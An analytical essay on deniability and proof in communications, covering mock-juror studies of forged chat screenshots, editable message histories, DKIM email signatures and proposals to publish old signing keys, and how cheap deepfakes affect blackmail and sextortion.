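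A participant who posted as moderncrypto at mkern.fastmail.fm (2014) proposed letting users edit their chat history with a swipe, so that anyone who had used the feature would know that a transcript proves little. Saitta expected that argument to fail in court as soon as the officer in charge of the evidence swore that nobody had tampered with the transcript. Saitta also thought that an editable history would undermine the basic purpose of a chat app, and that court cases are only a small part of the dangers that activists and other high-risk users face. Neither side had experimental evidence.

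### What mock jurors believed

Reitinger and colleagues ran the first test of whether deniability convinces ordinary people, with 1,200 American participants in two surveys. Each participant played a juror in the trial of a governor accused of taking a bribe. The prosecution's evidence was a screenshot of a text conversation. The defence said the screenshot was fake and, for most participants, offered some support for that claim.

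In the first survey, 66 of the 100 people who heard only the bare denial thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, and five thought he probably had not. When the denial came with any of the five kinds of supporting evidence, no more than 29 in 100 believed he had taken the bribe. Collins and colleagues report that, in the corresponding verdicts, 71% convicted on a bare denial and at most 26% convicted when the defence offered an expert explanation or a forging tool. The table gives the odds of a juror moving a step towards believing the governor, compared with a bare denial.

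| What the defence added | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Two cryptographers, in technical language | 5.6 |
| Two cryptographers, in plain language | 6.3 |
| The governor's app lets users edit any chat, with an example of a fake | 8.5 |
| The same app, with an editing tool that jurors could try | 10.7 |
| The governor's side had deliberately sent fake messages through the app | 7.0 |

In a second survey with 200 people in each group, letting jurors try the tool was significantly more convincing than having experts explain in plain language, but not significantly more convincing than telling jurors that the tool existed. Putting the cryptography in plain language made little difference. One participant objected that a lack of cryptographic proof does not mean that somebody faked the message.

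About 70% of all participants had faked a screenshot or thought they could, yet two-thirds of those who heard only a denial still believed the screenshot. They knew screenshots could be forged but did not apply that knowledge to the case until someone showed them how this one could have been forged.

The experiment probably overstates what experts could achieve in a real trial, since the prosecution called no expert of its own and had only the screenshot as evidence. The bare denial may also have seemed unusually weak, because a defendant who offers nothing in court to support a denial looks suspicious. One in ten people who were shown the bare denial said the defence had made them more inclined to believe the accusation.

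The conviction rates were also low in large part because of the trial setting. In the groups that heard supporting evidence, between 39% and 59% of jurors thought guilt and innocence equally likely, and nearly all of these jurors voted to acquit.

### What users say they want

People also trust chats a lot outside the courtroom. Yadav and colleagues asked 664 Americans to imagine someone telling them that a third person had spoken badly of them, and to rate their trust in the claim from 1 to 10. When they distrusted the accuser and trusted the accused, the average rating was 2.89 if the accuser only told them, and 6.19 if the accuser showed them the chat in the app. People who thought chats were easy to forge trusted them almost as much as people who thought they were hard to forge.

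In another scenario, an acquaintance claimed that the participant owed them $50 for dinner and showed a chat in which the participant seemed to admit it. Participants remembered no such debt, but seeing the chat made them more willing to accept it. If users don't believe that chats can be forged, a protocol that makes forgery possible mostly helps the forger.

For their own communications, 60.2% of participants wanted only non-repudiation, 12.7% wanted only deniability, and 4.5% wanted only anonymity. The rest wanted some combination. Almost all (98%) could describe an occasion when they had needed to prove what someone had sent, and 82% called this very important. About 61% had needed to be able to deny a message, but only 23% of participants called that very important.

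These answers may exaggerate the preference for proof. Earlier questions had asked participants to imagine checking other people's claims, which may have led them to think as recipients. Few people understood the alternative, deniability. When shown the description of it from OTR's website, only 0.6% picked the one correct statement and no others.

A survey of the general public is also weak evidence about the people cryptographers designed these systems for. Collins and colleagues cite interviews with activists in the Sudanese revolution, some of whom put decoy messages in their apps in case the authorities arrested them. A minority's serious need for deniability may still outweigh the convenience of proof for the majority.

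In *Deniable Encrypted Messaging*, Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built the editable history that members of the mailing list had only discussed. In their modified version of Signal, a user can press on any message, sent or received, and change its text, sender or time. The change appears only on that user's phone and leaves no visible mark.

The researchers tested the app with 35 students at an American university, using a dispute between two roommates about rent. One roommate said he had left his share on the table, and the other denied finding it. The students saw the chat on one roommate's phone and said whom they believed. The researchers then showed them a conflicting version of the same chat on the other roommate's phone and let them try the editing feature. The proportion of students with a strong opinion about who was right fell from 71.4% to 20%. Before the demonstration,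 31 of the 35 considered messages in the app at least somewhat trustworthy, and afterwards only six did.

Seeing two phones contradict each other would make anyone less sure, so this must account for some of that change, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of the editing tool. The study does suggest that people grasp deniability quickly once they have used it. Twenty students still opposed the feature, mostly because they feared misuse, while six favoured it and eight wanted a mix of deniability and accountability. Twenty-four wanted a way to freeze messages so that nobody could change them.

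### A model that includes the phone and the server

The experiments suggest that people judge a denial by whether the other person could really have forged the message. Collins and colleagues formalize this idea. In their definition, Bob accuses Alice and gives a judge evidence, perhaps his whole phone or only a screenshot. The judge may be a court, an employer or the public, and may also have server data and other information about the case. The system is deniable if someone could have produced equally convincing evidence without Alice's involvement.

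Write B for the contents of Bob's phone after a real conversation and S for the state of the server, and write B′ and S′ for the forged versions. J is the judge, who answers 1 for "genuine". The judge also sees Alice's public key pk, possibly Bob's secret key sk, whatever part f of the server's data comes out, and background information aux. The system is deniable if, for every judge,

| Pr[J(aux, pk, sk, f(S), B) = 1] − Pr[J(aux, pk, sk, f(S′), B′) = 1] | ≤ ν

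The number ν is how much better than chance the judge may do at telling real phones from forged ones before Alice loses plausible deniability. If ν is 0.1, a judge who accepts 90% of real phones as genuine must also accept at least 80% of forged ones.

The model also limits the forger to what Bob could do. If he can only use the app normally, he cannot make a message from Alice appear without her login or certificate. The judge can then always tell the real phone from the forged one, so the difference is 1 and Signal is not deniable. If Bob can edit the database without leaving traces, the difference can fall to zero. The same app can therefore be deniable for one pair of users and not for another.

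This definition of deniability assumes that Bob follows the protocol during the conversation and betrays Alice only later. An informant who plans ahead can get stronger evidence by using the secure hardware in many phones to certify what a program received, and Alice would not notice. This kind of deniability therefore protects better against a former friend or a thief than against an undercover agent.

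A message can still be useful evidence even when the protocol scores perfectly on this test. The test measures whether a judge could recognise a forgery, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often people forge. Suppose anyone can edit a chat without leaving a trace, but only one accuser in 50 would do so, and any message Alice really sent is still on Bob's phone. The ratio is then 1 divided by 0.02, or 50, and seeing the chat should raise a 10% belief in the accusation to about 85%. If one accuser in four would forge, the ratio is 4 and the belief should rise only to about 31%. Alice's denial becomes believable only when a fair number of people in Bob's position would be willing to frame her.

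Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan observe that cryptographic deniability has little value when readers trust whoever publishes the message.

### Letting users edit their messages

Collins and colleagues conclude that messaging services should either provide deniability that works in practice or stop claiming to offer it. They propose that Signal let every user change, delete or insert messages in the ordinary interface, including messages from other people. The app would make the same change in its stored database and keep no record of the edit. It would warn the user if an edit contradicted the last connection time held by the server, which a judge might obtain. Alice could then deny sending Bob a message even if he knew nothing about databases.

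Their other reason is fairness. At present, a rich defendant can hire a cryptographer to explain that someone could have forged a chat, and a poor one usually can't. With an edit button that everybody knew about, neither would need an expert to make that argument.

A button for forging transcripts would also make it easier to frame people. Surveys of court cases in the United States and Switzerland found that judges accepted WhatsApp chats and never considered cryptographic deniability. If Signal added the button, forgers could use it at once, while the public might take years to become more sceptical. Until then, innocent people would face more forgeries, and their denials would be little more likely to be believed.

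If the public did become sceptical, people who receive threats would lose some of their proof. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that deniability could stop a victim of abusive messages from proving who sent them, and that courts use messages on victims' phones to convict offenders. They answer that a chat is usually just one of several pieces of evidence. That may be true of most prosecutions, but someone who complains to an employer or a school about a colleague's messages may have no other evidence.

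Many people who want deniability might be better off with anonymity, as Collins and colleagues suggest. If nobody can connect an account with Alice, she doesn't need to deny sending messages from it. But Signal and WhatsApp tie accounts to phone numbers, and a friend who has saved her number already knows who she is.

### Proof for the platform alone

Messaging protocols can offer a middle ground between letting everyone prove who sent a message and letting nobody prove it. Rajendran and colleagues describe NOTRY, a protocol under development in which messages are deniable but the sender can later certify them. That would help someone who wants to show that she was quoted accurately, but the sender of a threat would have little reason to certify it. Message franking, which Collins and colleagues list among the ways to balance deniability and accountability, lets the recipient report a message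 without the sender's consent.

In the basic scheme, the sender's app computes a code c from the message and a random key k, which ties the two together. It encrypts the message and k, and sends them along with c, which it leaves unencrypted. The platform cannot read the message, but it uses its own secret key to compute a stamp from c, the names of the sender and recipient, and the time. It then delivers everything to the recipient, whose app checks that c matches the message and rejects the message if it doesn't.

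If the message is abusive, the recipient can send the platform the text, k, c and the stamp. The platform recomputes c and the stamp. If both match, it can tell that this sender's account sent exactly this message, because the recipient could not have made the stamp and cannot find a different text that fits c. The platform can then close the account. An outsider with the same files cannot verify the message, because checking the stamp requires the platform's secret key and the recipient could have computed c for any text.

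Under this scheme, the woman whose former partner threatens to publish a video could prove to the platform that he sent the threat, and he could still deny it to everyone else. The basic version requires the platform to know who is writing to whom, which sealed sender is meant to prevent. Cryptographers have designed more elaborate versions to avoid this requirement. All of them require Alice to trust the platform. If a court orders the platform to check a stamp, or an employee leaks the result, that result is as strong as a signature as evidence for anyone who believes the platform.

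## Email signatures and the proposal to publish old signing keys

While the designers of OTR and Signal tried to leave no proof of who wrote a message, email providers were adding such proof to almost every email without asking their users. They were using a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) to stop spam. As a result, someone who steals a mailbox today can often prove to strangers that emails sent years ago are authentic.

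### How DKIM works

Early email systems did not verify the sender's address, so a spammer could pose as anyone's bank or boss. DKIM lets the receiving server check which domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) an email came from. The company that runs the domain creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key on its mail server, and publishes the public key in the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to look up internet addresses.

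When a user sends an email, the server signs the text and most of the headers, which include details such as the sender and date. It adds the signature and a label called a selector to the headers. The receiving server uses the selector to find the public key, then uses the key to check the signature. If someone has altered the email on the way, or sent it from a server without the private key, the check fails and the receiving server can treat the email as suspect.

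A valid signature shows that the domain's server sent the email's exact text, but not who typed it. The account's owner can still claim that someone else broke in.

A DKIM signature only has to be checkable for the minutes or hours an email takes to arrive, but it stays in the mailbox, and anyone who has kept the public key can check it again later. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2021) reports that Jon Callas, one of DKIM's original authors, has called this an unintended design flaw.

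For some years the keys were too weak for a signature to prove much. The cryptographer Matthew Green recounts in a blog post, *Ok Google* (2020), that the researcher Zachary Harris pointed out the weakness in 2012. Google and several other companies used keys that a person could crack in hours on rented computers, and Harris demonstrated this by forging emails from Google's founders. Providers then switched to much longer keys, which stopped the forgeries but also made each signature lasting proof.

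### The Podesta and Hunter Biden emails

In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails that hackers had stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Readers had little reason to trust a leak from an unknown source, so WikiLeaks displayed the result of the DKIM check with each email and explained to journalists what it proved. Collins and colleagues recount that some senders claimed somebody had tampered with their emails, but the signatures proved that the text was unchanged.

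The signatures helped the thieves, who did not have to persuade anyone that they were honest. They also helped voters, who could discuss what a candidate's staff had written without first settling whether the emails were real. But a signature authenticates only the email that carries it, and cannot show what a leaker left out.

Specter and colleagues accept that the leak might well have happened without DKIM. Podesta was important enough that reporters would have checked his emails in other ways, for example by comparing timestamps and locations with known events.

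The signature probably mattered more in 2020, when several people had files that supposedly came from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Journalists were sceptical about where the files came from. The holders gave one email from 2015 to the security researcher Rob Graham, who found that its DKIM signature was valid. Google had used the signing key only from 2012 to 2016, but other people had saved the public half. The check was strong evidence that the email was real, but not that the other files were, or that the holders' account of the laptop was true.

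News organisations have used DKIM in other political stories. In 2017, ProPublica checked emails that one of Donald Trump's lawyers, Marc Kasowitz, had allegedly sent to a critic. In 2018, the Associated Press checked leaked emails about a Russian lawyer who had met Donald Trump Jr., and has since published a tool that lets others run such checks.

A forger without the private key has almost no chance of producing a valid signature, so a valid signature is very strong evidence that an email is real. A reader who thought a leaked email was as likely to be fake as real should be nearly certain that it is real once the signature checks out.

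### Green's proposal

Green asked Google to replace its DKIM keys every few weeks and then publish the old private keys. Anyone could then write an email, date it to the period when Google used one of those keys, and give it a valid signature. If an email from that period leaked later, its signature would not be evidence that the email was genuine, and the reader in the example above would be back at 50%.

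Publishing old signing keys should not help spammers, because a receiving server looks up the sender's key in the DNS, and Google would already have removed the old one. Replacing keys without publishing the old signing keys would achieve much less, because people archive the public keys and can still use them to verify old emails, as the Hunter Biden email showed.

Green suggested that Google begin with its keys from 2016 and earlier, since keeping them secret no longer protected anyone from spam. He added that providers are unlikely to guard these keys as closely as their most valuable secrets, so attackers might already have stolen some. Anyone with a stolen key could forge old emails that everyone else would believe, and publishing the keys would remove that advantage.

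Green acknowledges that the proposal fails if a thief publishes an email before Google releases the key, because the signature must then have existed when only Google could have made it. A hacker with continuing access to an account could exploit this by registering each new email with a public timestamping service, such as a blockchain. Green answers that the more pressing danger is a thief who breaks in once and takes years of old mail, and that the proposal works against that thief.

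### KeyForge

Specter, Park and Green wanted to reduce how long an email remains provable, from weeks to minutes. Changing the key in the DNS every few minutes would be impractical because servers keep copies of old DNS entries and administrators often make the changes by hand. Their system, KeyForge, keeps one public key in place for two years but lets the provider make past signatures forgeable in batches that each cover a few minutes.

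It relies on a new kind of signature, called forward-forgeable. The server signs each message m under a tag τ, which stands for a period of time. Later it can release "expiry information", η, for that tag. Anyone who has η can sign any message under τ, but cannot use it to forge signatures under tags that have not expired.

The forgeries also have to be indistinguishable from real signatures. The formal test gives an observer η and one signature, which is genuine or forged depending on a hidden coin flip b. If b′ is the observer's guess, the scheme must satisfy

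Pr[b′ = b] ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is negligibly small. In other words, the observer can do no better than guess.

To limit how much information the provider must publish, KeyForge arranges its keys in a tree. The master private key generates a key for each year, each year's key generates keys for its months, each month's key generates keys for its days, and each day's key generates keys for its 15-minute periods. Anyone with a day's key can compute all 96 keys below it, but not the key for any other day. When a day is over, the provider can therefore publish one key instead of 96. Over two years, the published information averages about 4 kilobytes with a four-level tree, compared with 4.5 megabytes if the provider listed every period separately.

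The delay before publishing a key has to be longer than an email takes to arrive. Otherwise a spammer could use a newly published key to forge an email that a receiving server would still accept. Specter and colleagues estimated delivery times from the Podesta emails. Of the 48,246 messages with readable timestamps, 47,349 (98%) arrived in under 12 minutes, so they chose 15 minutes and added another five to allow for inaccurate clocks. An email sent at 10:07 would carry a signature for the period containing 10:22, which runs from 10:15 to 10:30, and the provider would publish that period's key at 10:35.

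One man's mailbox provides limited evidence for a rule about all email. The email standard lets servers keep trying to deliver a message for about four days, and some spam filters hold mail from unfamiliar senders for 15 minutes. Specter and colleagues suggest allowing an extra 17 minutes for the first email to a new domain, but some legitimate emails would still arrive too late to pass the check.

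They tested two versions of KeyForge on a 2017 laptop, along with TimeForge, a related system described below.

| System | Signature size | Time to sign | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM with its usual RSA-2048 signature | 256 bytes | 0.93 ms | 0.05 ms |
| KeyForge, built from ordinary signatures | 160 bytes | 0.13 ms | 0.13 ms |
| KeyForge, built from identity-based signatures | 98 bytes | 0.34 ms | 3.36 ms |
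| TimeForge | 841 bytes | 24.58 ms | 23.24 ms |

KeyForge signs faster than ordinary DKIM but verifies more slowly. The slower verification should hardly matter, since just reading an email from the disk and computing its hash took about 10 milliseconds on average. KeyForge's signatures are smaller than RSA signatures but not smaller than the 64-byte signatures of Ed25519, a newer algorithm that DKIM also permits. Ed25519 is also faster than either version of KeyForge. Still, the overhead seems too low to be a good reason for a large provider to refuse KeyForge.

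KeyForge's main practical weakness is that users depend on their provider to keep publishing keys. TimeForge avoids this dependence by having the server attach a proof that it holds either a valid signature on the email or an official timestamp from a later time. Once that time comes, the timestamp is public, so anyone can produce the same proof. The table shows why TimeForge is not yet practical.

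Neither system protects against a hacker who watches an account and publishes each email within minutes. Specter and colleagues designed KeyForge+ to address this attack. It lets any user ask a server for a forged email addressed only to that user. If Bob publishes an email from Alice the moment it arrives, it could be a forgery he requested from her provider. Nobody could use this feature to send spam to others, but every provider would have to run a service that produces forgeries, which is a much larger change to the email system.

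### Who publishes keys, and who archives them

Some people who run their own mail servers have adopted Green's idea. The developer Ian Jackson wrote dkim-rotate, a free program that automatically replaces signing keys and publishes the old private keys on a web server. Its manual describes them as "deliberately leaked". Emails become deniable within a few days, and each carries a header warning anyone who checks it later that the key is public. Jackson released version 1.0 in August 2023, after running an earlier version on his own servers for a year without trouble.

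Large providers do not appear to have published their old signing keys. In *DKIM* (diziet, 2023), the post announcing the release, Jackson guessed that most readers' providers were not doing so. After a commenter mentioned the email company Fastmail, he tested some old messages and estimated that it changed its keys every two or three weeks. Fastmail did not release the private keys, however. Gmail changed its keys less often. In October 2024, its usual selector was still 20230601, the date of its last key change (June 1, 2023).

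In August 2020, members of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the standards for email, discussed publishing old signing keys on a mailing list. Dave Crocker, an editor of the DKIM standard, wrote that DKIM was meant for data in transit and needed no long-term recovery mechanism. Brandon Long (2020), in *DKIM key rotation best practice*, replied that publishing a private key was the opposite of recovery, since it gave people plausible deniability. In the same thread, Mike Specter (2020) quoted Stephen Farrell as saying he would like to see the practice "well-defined and used".

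The IETF is now drafting DKIM2, a successor to DKIM that does not include the proposal to publish old signing keys. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), who work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, do not discuss deniability among the security considerations in their November 2026 draft, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) gives advice on changing keys but does not suggest publishing old ones either.

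DKIM2 could make stolen email easier to authenticate. Its signatures will cover when a message was sent and the address it was delivered to, and each server that forwards the message will add its own signature. A thief could then prove who received an email as well as which domain sent it. Under the draft, receiving servers should not fully accept a signature made more than 14 days before delivery, but this won't stop anyone from verifying the signature years later. But the limit could make Green's proposal easier to carry out, because a provider could publish a key two weeks after retiring it without disrupting legitimate mail.

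Others are working to keep old emails verifiable. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes a collection of about a million public keys, which the group built partly for journalists and lawyers. The DNS does not list a domain's selectors, so volunteers supplied selectors from their own inboxes. ZK Email added others from leaked emails and public lists, then tried them on a million popular websites, which cost about $360 in computing.

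The group can also recover some keys that nobody saved. An RSA signature s on a value m, computed from the email, satisfies s^e = m modulo n, where n is the main part of the public key and e is usually 65,537. The number s^e − m is therefore a multiple of n. With two emails signed by the same key, one can compute

gcd(s₁^e − m₁, s₂^e − m₂)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, and get n, sometimes multiplied by a small number that is easy to remove. ZK Email recovered many old Gmail keys in this way.

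A forger could sign two emails with his own key, and the same calculation would return that key. A recovered key is good evidence only if something else connects it to the domain, such as emails from unrelated people that yield the same key. Using the archive also requires some trust in ZK Email's server, since most DNS entries are unsigned and no other server confirms the keys. But the archive shows that deleting the public key is not enough to make old emails deniable, so a provider would have to release the private key.

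### The accountability objection

Powerful people seldom release their own damaging emails, so the public often learns of them from leaks. DKIM lets a reporter authenticate a leaked email without trusting the source, and lets readers check it without trusting the reporter. Green himself argues that doubts about a source may be serious enough to stop a national news organisation from publishing. If he is right, releasing the keys would keep some true stories out of the news. It would also let officials make false denials that are hard to refute, which amounts to deliberately creating a liar's dividend.

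Publishing keys could hurt innocent people too. If hackers alter stolen emails before releasing them, as they did with some of the Macron documents, the victim can currently point out that the altered version fails the DKIM check. Once the key is public, the hackers can sign the altered version so that it passes. A person who receives threats by email would also lose an easy way to prove which domain sent them.

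Green's main reply is that the signatures reward theft by proving that stolen emails are authentic. So far they have mostly exposed politicians, and many people were pleased with the results, but anyone who guesses a password can get the same proof. In a 2013 breach, attackers compromised all three billion Yahoo accounts. Green calls taking this proof away from criminals "an unalloyed good" and points out that people who want to sign their emails can use other tools.

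That last point doesn't answer the objection, because an official who writes something incriminating won't choose to sign it. Jackson addresses the objection more directly. He admits that avoiding proof "sounds a bit like lying", but says the doubt concerns facts that ought to be private. An email is between the sender and the recipient, and he thinks an email system should serve its user's interests even when other people would like proof. This argument is persuasive for a love letter, but much less so for a minister's email about a government contract.

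Specter and colleagues reply that journalists could still investigate. Long before DKIM, reporters authenticated handwritten letters by corroborating them and checking details. That takes work, so it suits a few important documents, whereas DKIM authenticates an entire stolen mailbox automatically. They also argue that if emails are to remain provable, someone should decide that deliberately, because so far it has happened by accident.

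The evidence that DKIM helps blackmailers is thin. All the cases Green names involve politics, and none involves a private person whose blackmailer relied on a signature. Successful blackmail usually stays secret, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. But in the experiment by Reitinger and colleagues, most mock jurors believed a screenshot with no cryptographic proof, and an employer or a husband is unlikely to run a DKIM check. Publishing keys would make the most difference when the audience is expert or suspicious, such as a newspaper or a buyer of stolen data who doesn't know the seller. Green's proposal would therefore probably help public figures more than the ordinary people he wants to protect.

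A compromise might be to let signatures expire at different speeds for different kinds of email. KeyForge lets a provider make some signatures expire slowly or never, which Specter and colleagues suggest for emails from banks and employers. A government could use the same option to keep its official email provable for decades, while signatures on personal email expired within the hour. That would not have covered Podesta's emails, which were in a Google account.

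### What the servers still record

A provider that publishes its keys may still have other records of what its users sent. Collins and colleagues applied their model of deniability to KeyForge and found that such records can defeat deniability. Under KeyForge+, for example, the server could log Bob's request for a forged email differently from a real email by Alice, or store the two in separate databases. A judge who obtained the records could then tell the forged email from the real one. Publishing old keys alone has a similar weakness, since an email that somebody forges at home will not appear in the provider's delivery logs for the date it bears.

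Specter and colleagues did not claim to protect against this. They assumed that users trust their own provider, and tried to stop thieves from convincing outsiders that stolen emails are genuine. But the finding means that the scheme works only if providers keep few records or refuse to hand them over.

This weakness is partly an advantage for accountability. A blackmailer with a stolen mailbox could not prove the emails were genuine, but a court investigating a bribe could order the provider to produce its logs, and the same logs could clear someone framed by a forger. A government hunting for a dissident's contacts could also demand them. Newspapers could not, so reporters would lose a kind of proof that prosecutors and police would still have.

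## Blackmail, leaked intimate images and false accusations against private people

A blackmailer with an intimate video seldom needs a cryptographic signature to prove it is real, because the people he threatens to show it to will judge it by watching it. Whether doubt about recordings protects ordinary people depends on whether a victim's family, colleagues or classmates would believe the video, and on how much it would hurt her even if they didn't.

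### The claim that fakes weaken blackmail

The argument that deepfakes could help victims of leaked intimate images is almost as old as deepfakes themselves. In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses, and a community formed to make more. When outsiders condemned it, a member called Gravity_Horse wrote a defence, which Sophos News' *AI fake porn could cast any of us* reported in January 2018. Gravity_Horse admitted that the videos were degrading to women, but wrote that "if anything can be real, nothing is real" and argued that the videos would make revenge porn (real intimate recordings published without consent) less effective, because people could dismiss it as fake.

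Gravity_Horse had an obvious interest in excusing the hobby, but that does not make the argument wrong. In the same post, Gravity_Horse suggested that people should be glad that hobbyists, and not blackmailers, had the technology. The reporter asked why blackmailers would ignore a free app, but hoped that Gravity_Horse was right about revenge porn.

In *Implications of Synthetic Media*, a blog post from April 2022, Nicholas Johnson wrote that blackmail with photos, video or audio would become impossible once the public knew how easy deepfakes were to make, because no third party could be sure that the material was real. He had first assumed that deepfakes would make blackmail easier, since a blackmailer could generate whatever he needed. He also had a hunch that people would send more nude pictures of themselves, since they could claim the pictures were fake if they reached the wrong people.

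The philosopher Thomas Wells bases a similar argument on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone can cheaply make a convincing intimate image of anyone else.
2. This is common knowledge.
3. An intimate image therefore gives people no good reason to believe that the person in it did what it shows, and everyone knows that others have no good reason either.
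4. A threat to publish an image is frightening because of what people would believe.
5. Such threats therefore lose their force, and blackmailers stop making them.

Common knowledge helps here because shame depends on what people think others think. A colleague who privately suspects that a video is real may still treat the woman in it normally if the whole office can say that it is probably fake. Shunning her would mean admitting that he took the video seriously. The argument can therefore work even if many people believe the video is real, as long as they all have a respectable excuse for ignoring it.

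### What a threat is worth

Part of the damage from publication does not depend on belief. Call this H. It includes the humiliation of strangers looking at the image, and the harassment that follows. Call the further damage B if everybody believes the image, such as a lost job or a broken marriage, and let q be the share of the audience who believe it. The damage the blackmailer threatens is then

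H + qB

The argument from common knowledge depends on H being small and q falling a long way. Suppose H is $2,000 and B is $10,000. If q, the share of people who would believe the image, falls from 95% to 40%, the threat falls from $11,500 to $6,000.

But the same cheap software that creates the doubt also makes it easier to threaten people. A victim's expected loss in a year is the damage from publication multiplied by the chance that somebody threatens her and follows through. For simplicity, the table assumes that every threat is carried out.

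| | Share who believe | Damage threatened | Yearly chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap forgery | 0.95 | 11,500 | 1% | 115 |
| More doubt, same number of threats | 0.40 | 6,000 | 1% | 60 |
| More doubt and more threats | 0.40 | 6,000 | 3% | 180 |
| More threats, no extra doubt | 0.95 | 11,500 | 3% | 345 |

If the yearly chance of a threat rises from 1% to 3%, her expected loss rises from 115 to 180, although each threat is only about half as bad. With these numbers, she is better off overall only if threats become less than 1.9 times as common. If they triple, the share who believe has to fall to about 18% to bring her expected loss back to 115. Doubt still helps her, since her expected loss would be 345 without it, but that doubt exists only because the software does.

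The averages also cover people whose risks differ. Someone whose former partner already has a real video of her benefits from doubt about whether it is real, and may face little extra risk from fakes. Someone who has never let anyone film her was almost safe from this kind of blackmail before, so fabricated images are a new danger to her, which doubt reduces but does not remove.

Blackmailers will stop making threats only if threats become unprofitable. Suppose one victim in 20 pays a demand for 1,000, and each attempt takes time and effort worth 30 to the blackmailer. He takes in 50 per attempt on average, for a profit of 20. If doubt halves what victims will pay but software cuts his costs to 5, he takes in 25 and still makes 20, so he has no reason to stop. He may even make more attempts, because each one takes less of his time.

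Victims who thought calmly would often refuse to pay. ConnectSafely's *Sextortion Prevention for Teens* reports that about one in six victims had their images or information released. If refusing carried that risk and paying removed it, it would be worth paying at most 1,000 to avoid 6,000 worth of harm. In practice, paying is worth less than that because it rarely stops the blackmail, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2026), the American charity that receives reports of child exploitation. People pay because they are frightened, and the formula leaves out this fear, which is itself a harm and begins when the message arrives.

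### Harm that does not depend on belief

The case of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub suggests that H can be very large. In April 2018, after she had criticised India's ruling party, somebody put her face into a pornographic video, which spread across the country. She told The World (2019), a public radio programme, that a contact had sent her the video with a warning and that she froze after three or four frames. The video also reached her father's and brother's phones. She vomited, went to hospital, and had palpitations for two days.

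Ayyub was telling the truth, and her family and friends never doubted her, but their belief hardly reduced what strangers did to her. According to Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, people posted her home address with the claim that she was available for sex, sent her rape and death threats, and left her afraid to go outside. She stopped writing for months. Officers at a New Delhi police station refused to take her complaint because it was "just a porn video".

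It is less clear what the wider public believed. Dana Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, writes that few people thought the video was real. Ayyub pointed out that the hair and body were wrong, but feared that an ordinary viewer would look only at the face and recognise her. A year later, people were still replying to her posts with remarks about her performance in the video. They may have believed it or only wanted to hurt her, and it would be hard for her to tell which. If Ayyub is right about ordinary viewers, some of the damage came from people believing the video. The case also involved a well-known journalist and a political campaign, so an unknown person would probably attract fewer threats from strangers.

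Mahr argues that people who make sexual deepfakes often want to show a woman that they can display her however they like, not to deceive anyone. Mahr calls this "visual coercion". On this view, public scepticism about images does little to help when the purpose is to harass or humiliate. Mahr adds that the mere existence of an image can distress and isolate victims, even when friends and family know it is fake.

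This is persuasive for harassment. It is a weaker objection to the claim about blackmail, because many blackmailers want money and choose something they expect the victim's family to believe. Much of the research Mahr cites on anxiety, depression and lost jobs also concerns the spread of intimate images in general, including real ones. Those victims suffered H and B together, so the studies cannot show how much better off they would have been if nobody had believed the images. Nobody seems to have measured the two separately, and the figures of 2,000 and 10,000 could easily be reversed.

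Claire Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, gives a reason to object to sexual deepfakes that does not depend on anyone suffering harm. Starting with ordinary photographs, she argues that making a sexual image of someone requires its own consent, separate from consent to sex. A hidden camera in a holiday flat therefore wrongs a couple even if they were happy to sleep together. Benn identifies two connections that can make an image "of" a particular person, and deepfakes usually have both: the person is recognisable in the image, and the image derives from a photograph of them.

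Benn argues that even a harmless photograph, such as a holiday picture a woman posted herself, can become pornography when somebody puts it in a new setting. She uses an example from the philosopher Michael Rea, a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe that was not pornography in *Life* magazine but would have been in *Hustler*. Adding a woman's face to a sex scene changes the setting in the same way, so it also needs her consent.

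If Benn is right, a deepfake wrongs a woman even if everyone knows it is fake, and arguably even if only its maker ever sees it, so doubt about whether it is real does not remove the wrong. A woman whose former partner threatens to send a real video to her colleagues could tell them it is a deepfake. If they believe her, they will think that somebody made sexual images of her without permission, and she may find that nearly as humiliating as having them think he leaked a real recording.

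Still, a successful denial would have reduced one harm, the loss of her privacy. Benn argues that a deepfake does not, strictly speaking, violate privacy, because it reveals nothing about what the person has actually done. A real video does reveal this, and a successful denial hides it again, or at least leaves her colleagues unsure of it.

### Sextortion with real and fabricated images

Sextortion is blackmail in which someone threatens to release sexual images of the victim. The blackmailer usually demands money or more images. The best recent figures are mostly about young people, and they differ on how often the images are fabricated.

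Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024 for *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 that autumn for *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025). Thorn also published *The state of sextortion in 2025*, which gives a figure for deepfakes among victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints from the American public.

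| Source | How common sextortion is | How often the images or methods were artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Wolbers and colleagues | 11.3% had experienced it | 41.4% of victims said the material was digitally manipulated |
| Thorn | 20% of teenagers had experienced it | 13% of victims reported an AI-generated deepfake nude |
| FBI | More than 75,000 submissions in 2025 | 1,764 of 89,129 extortion complaints (2%) mentioned AI |

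Much of the gap must come from the questions. "Digitally manipulated" could cover a cropped or retouched real photograph as well as a deepfake. The FBI's 2% covers extortion of every kind and includes cases where AI may only have written the messages, so it is not a count of fabricated images. People who had sent a real picture may also not notice that the blackmailer's version is fake. Still, most victims in each survey did not report a fabricated image, and real images still seem to be the larger problem.

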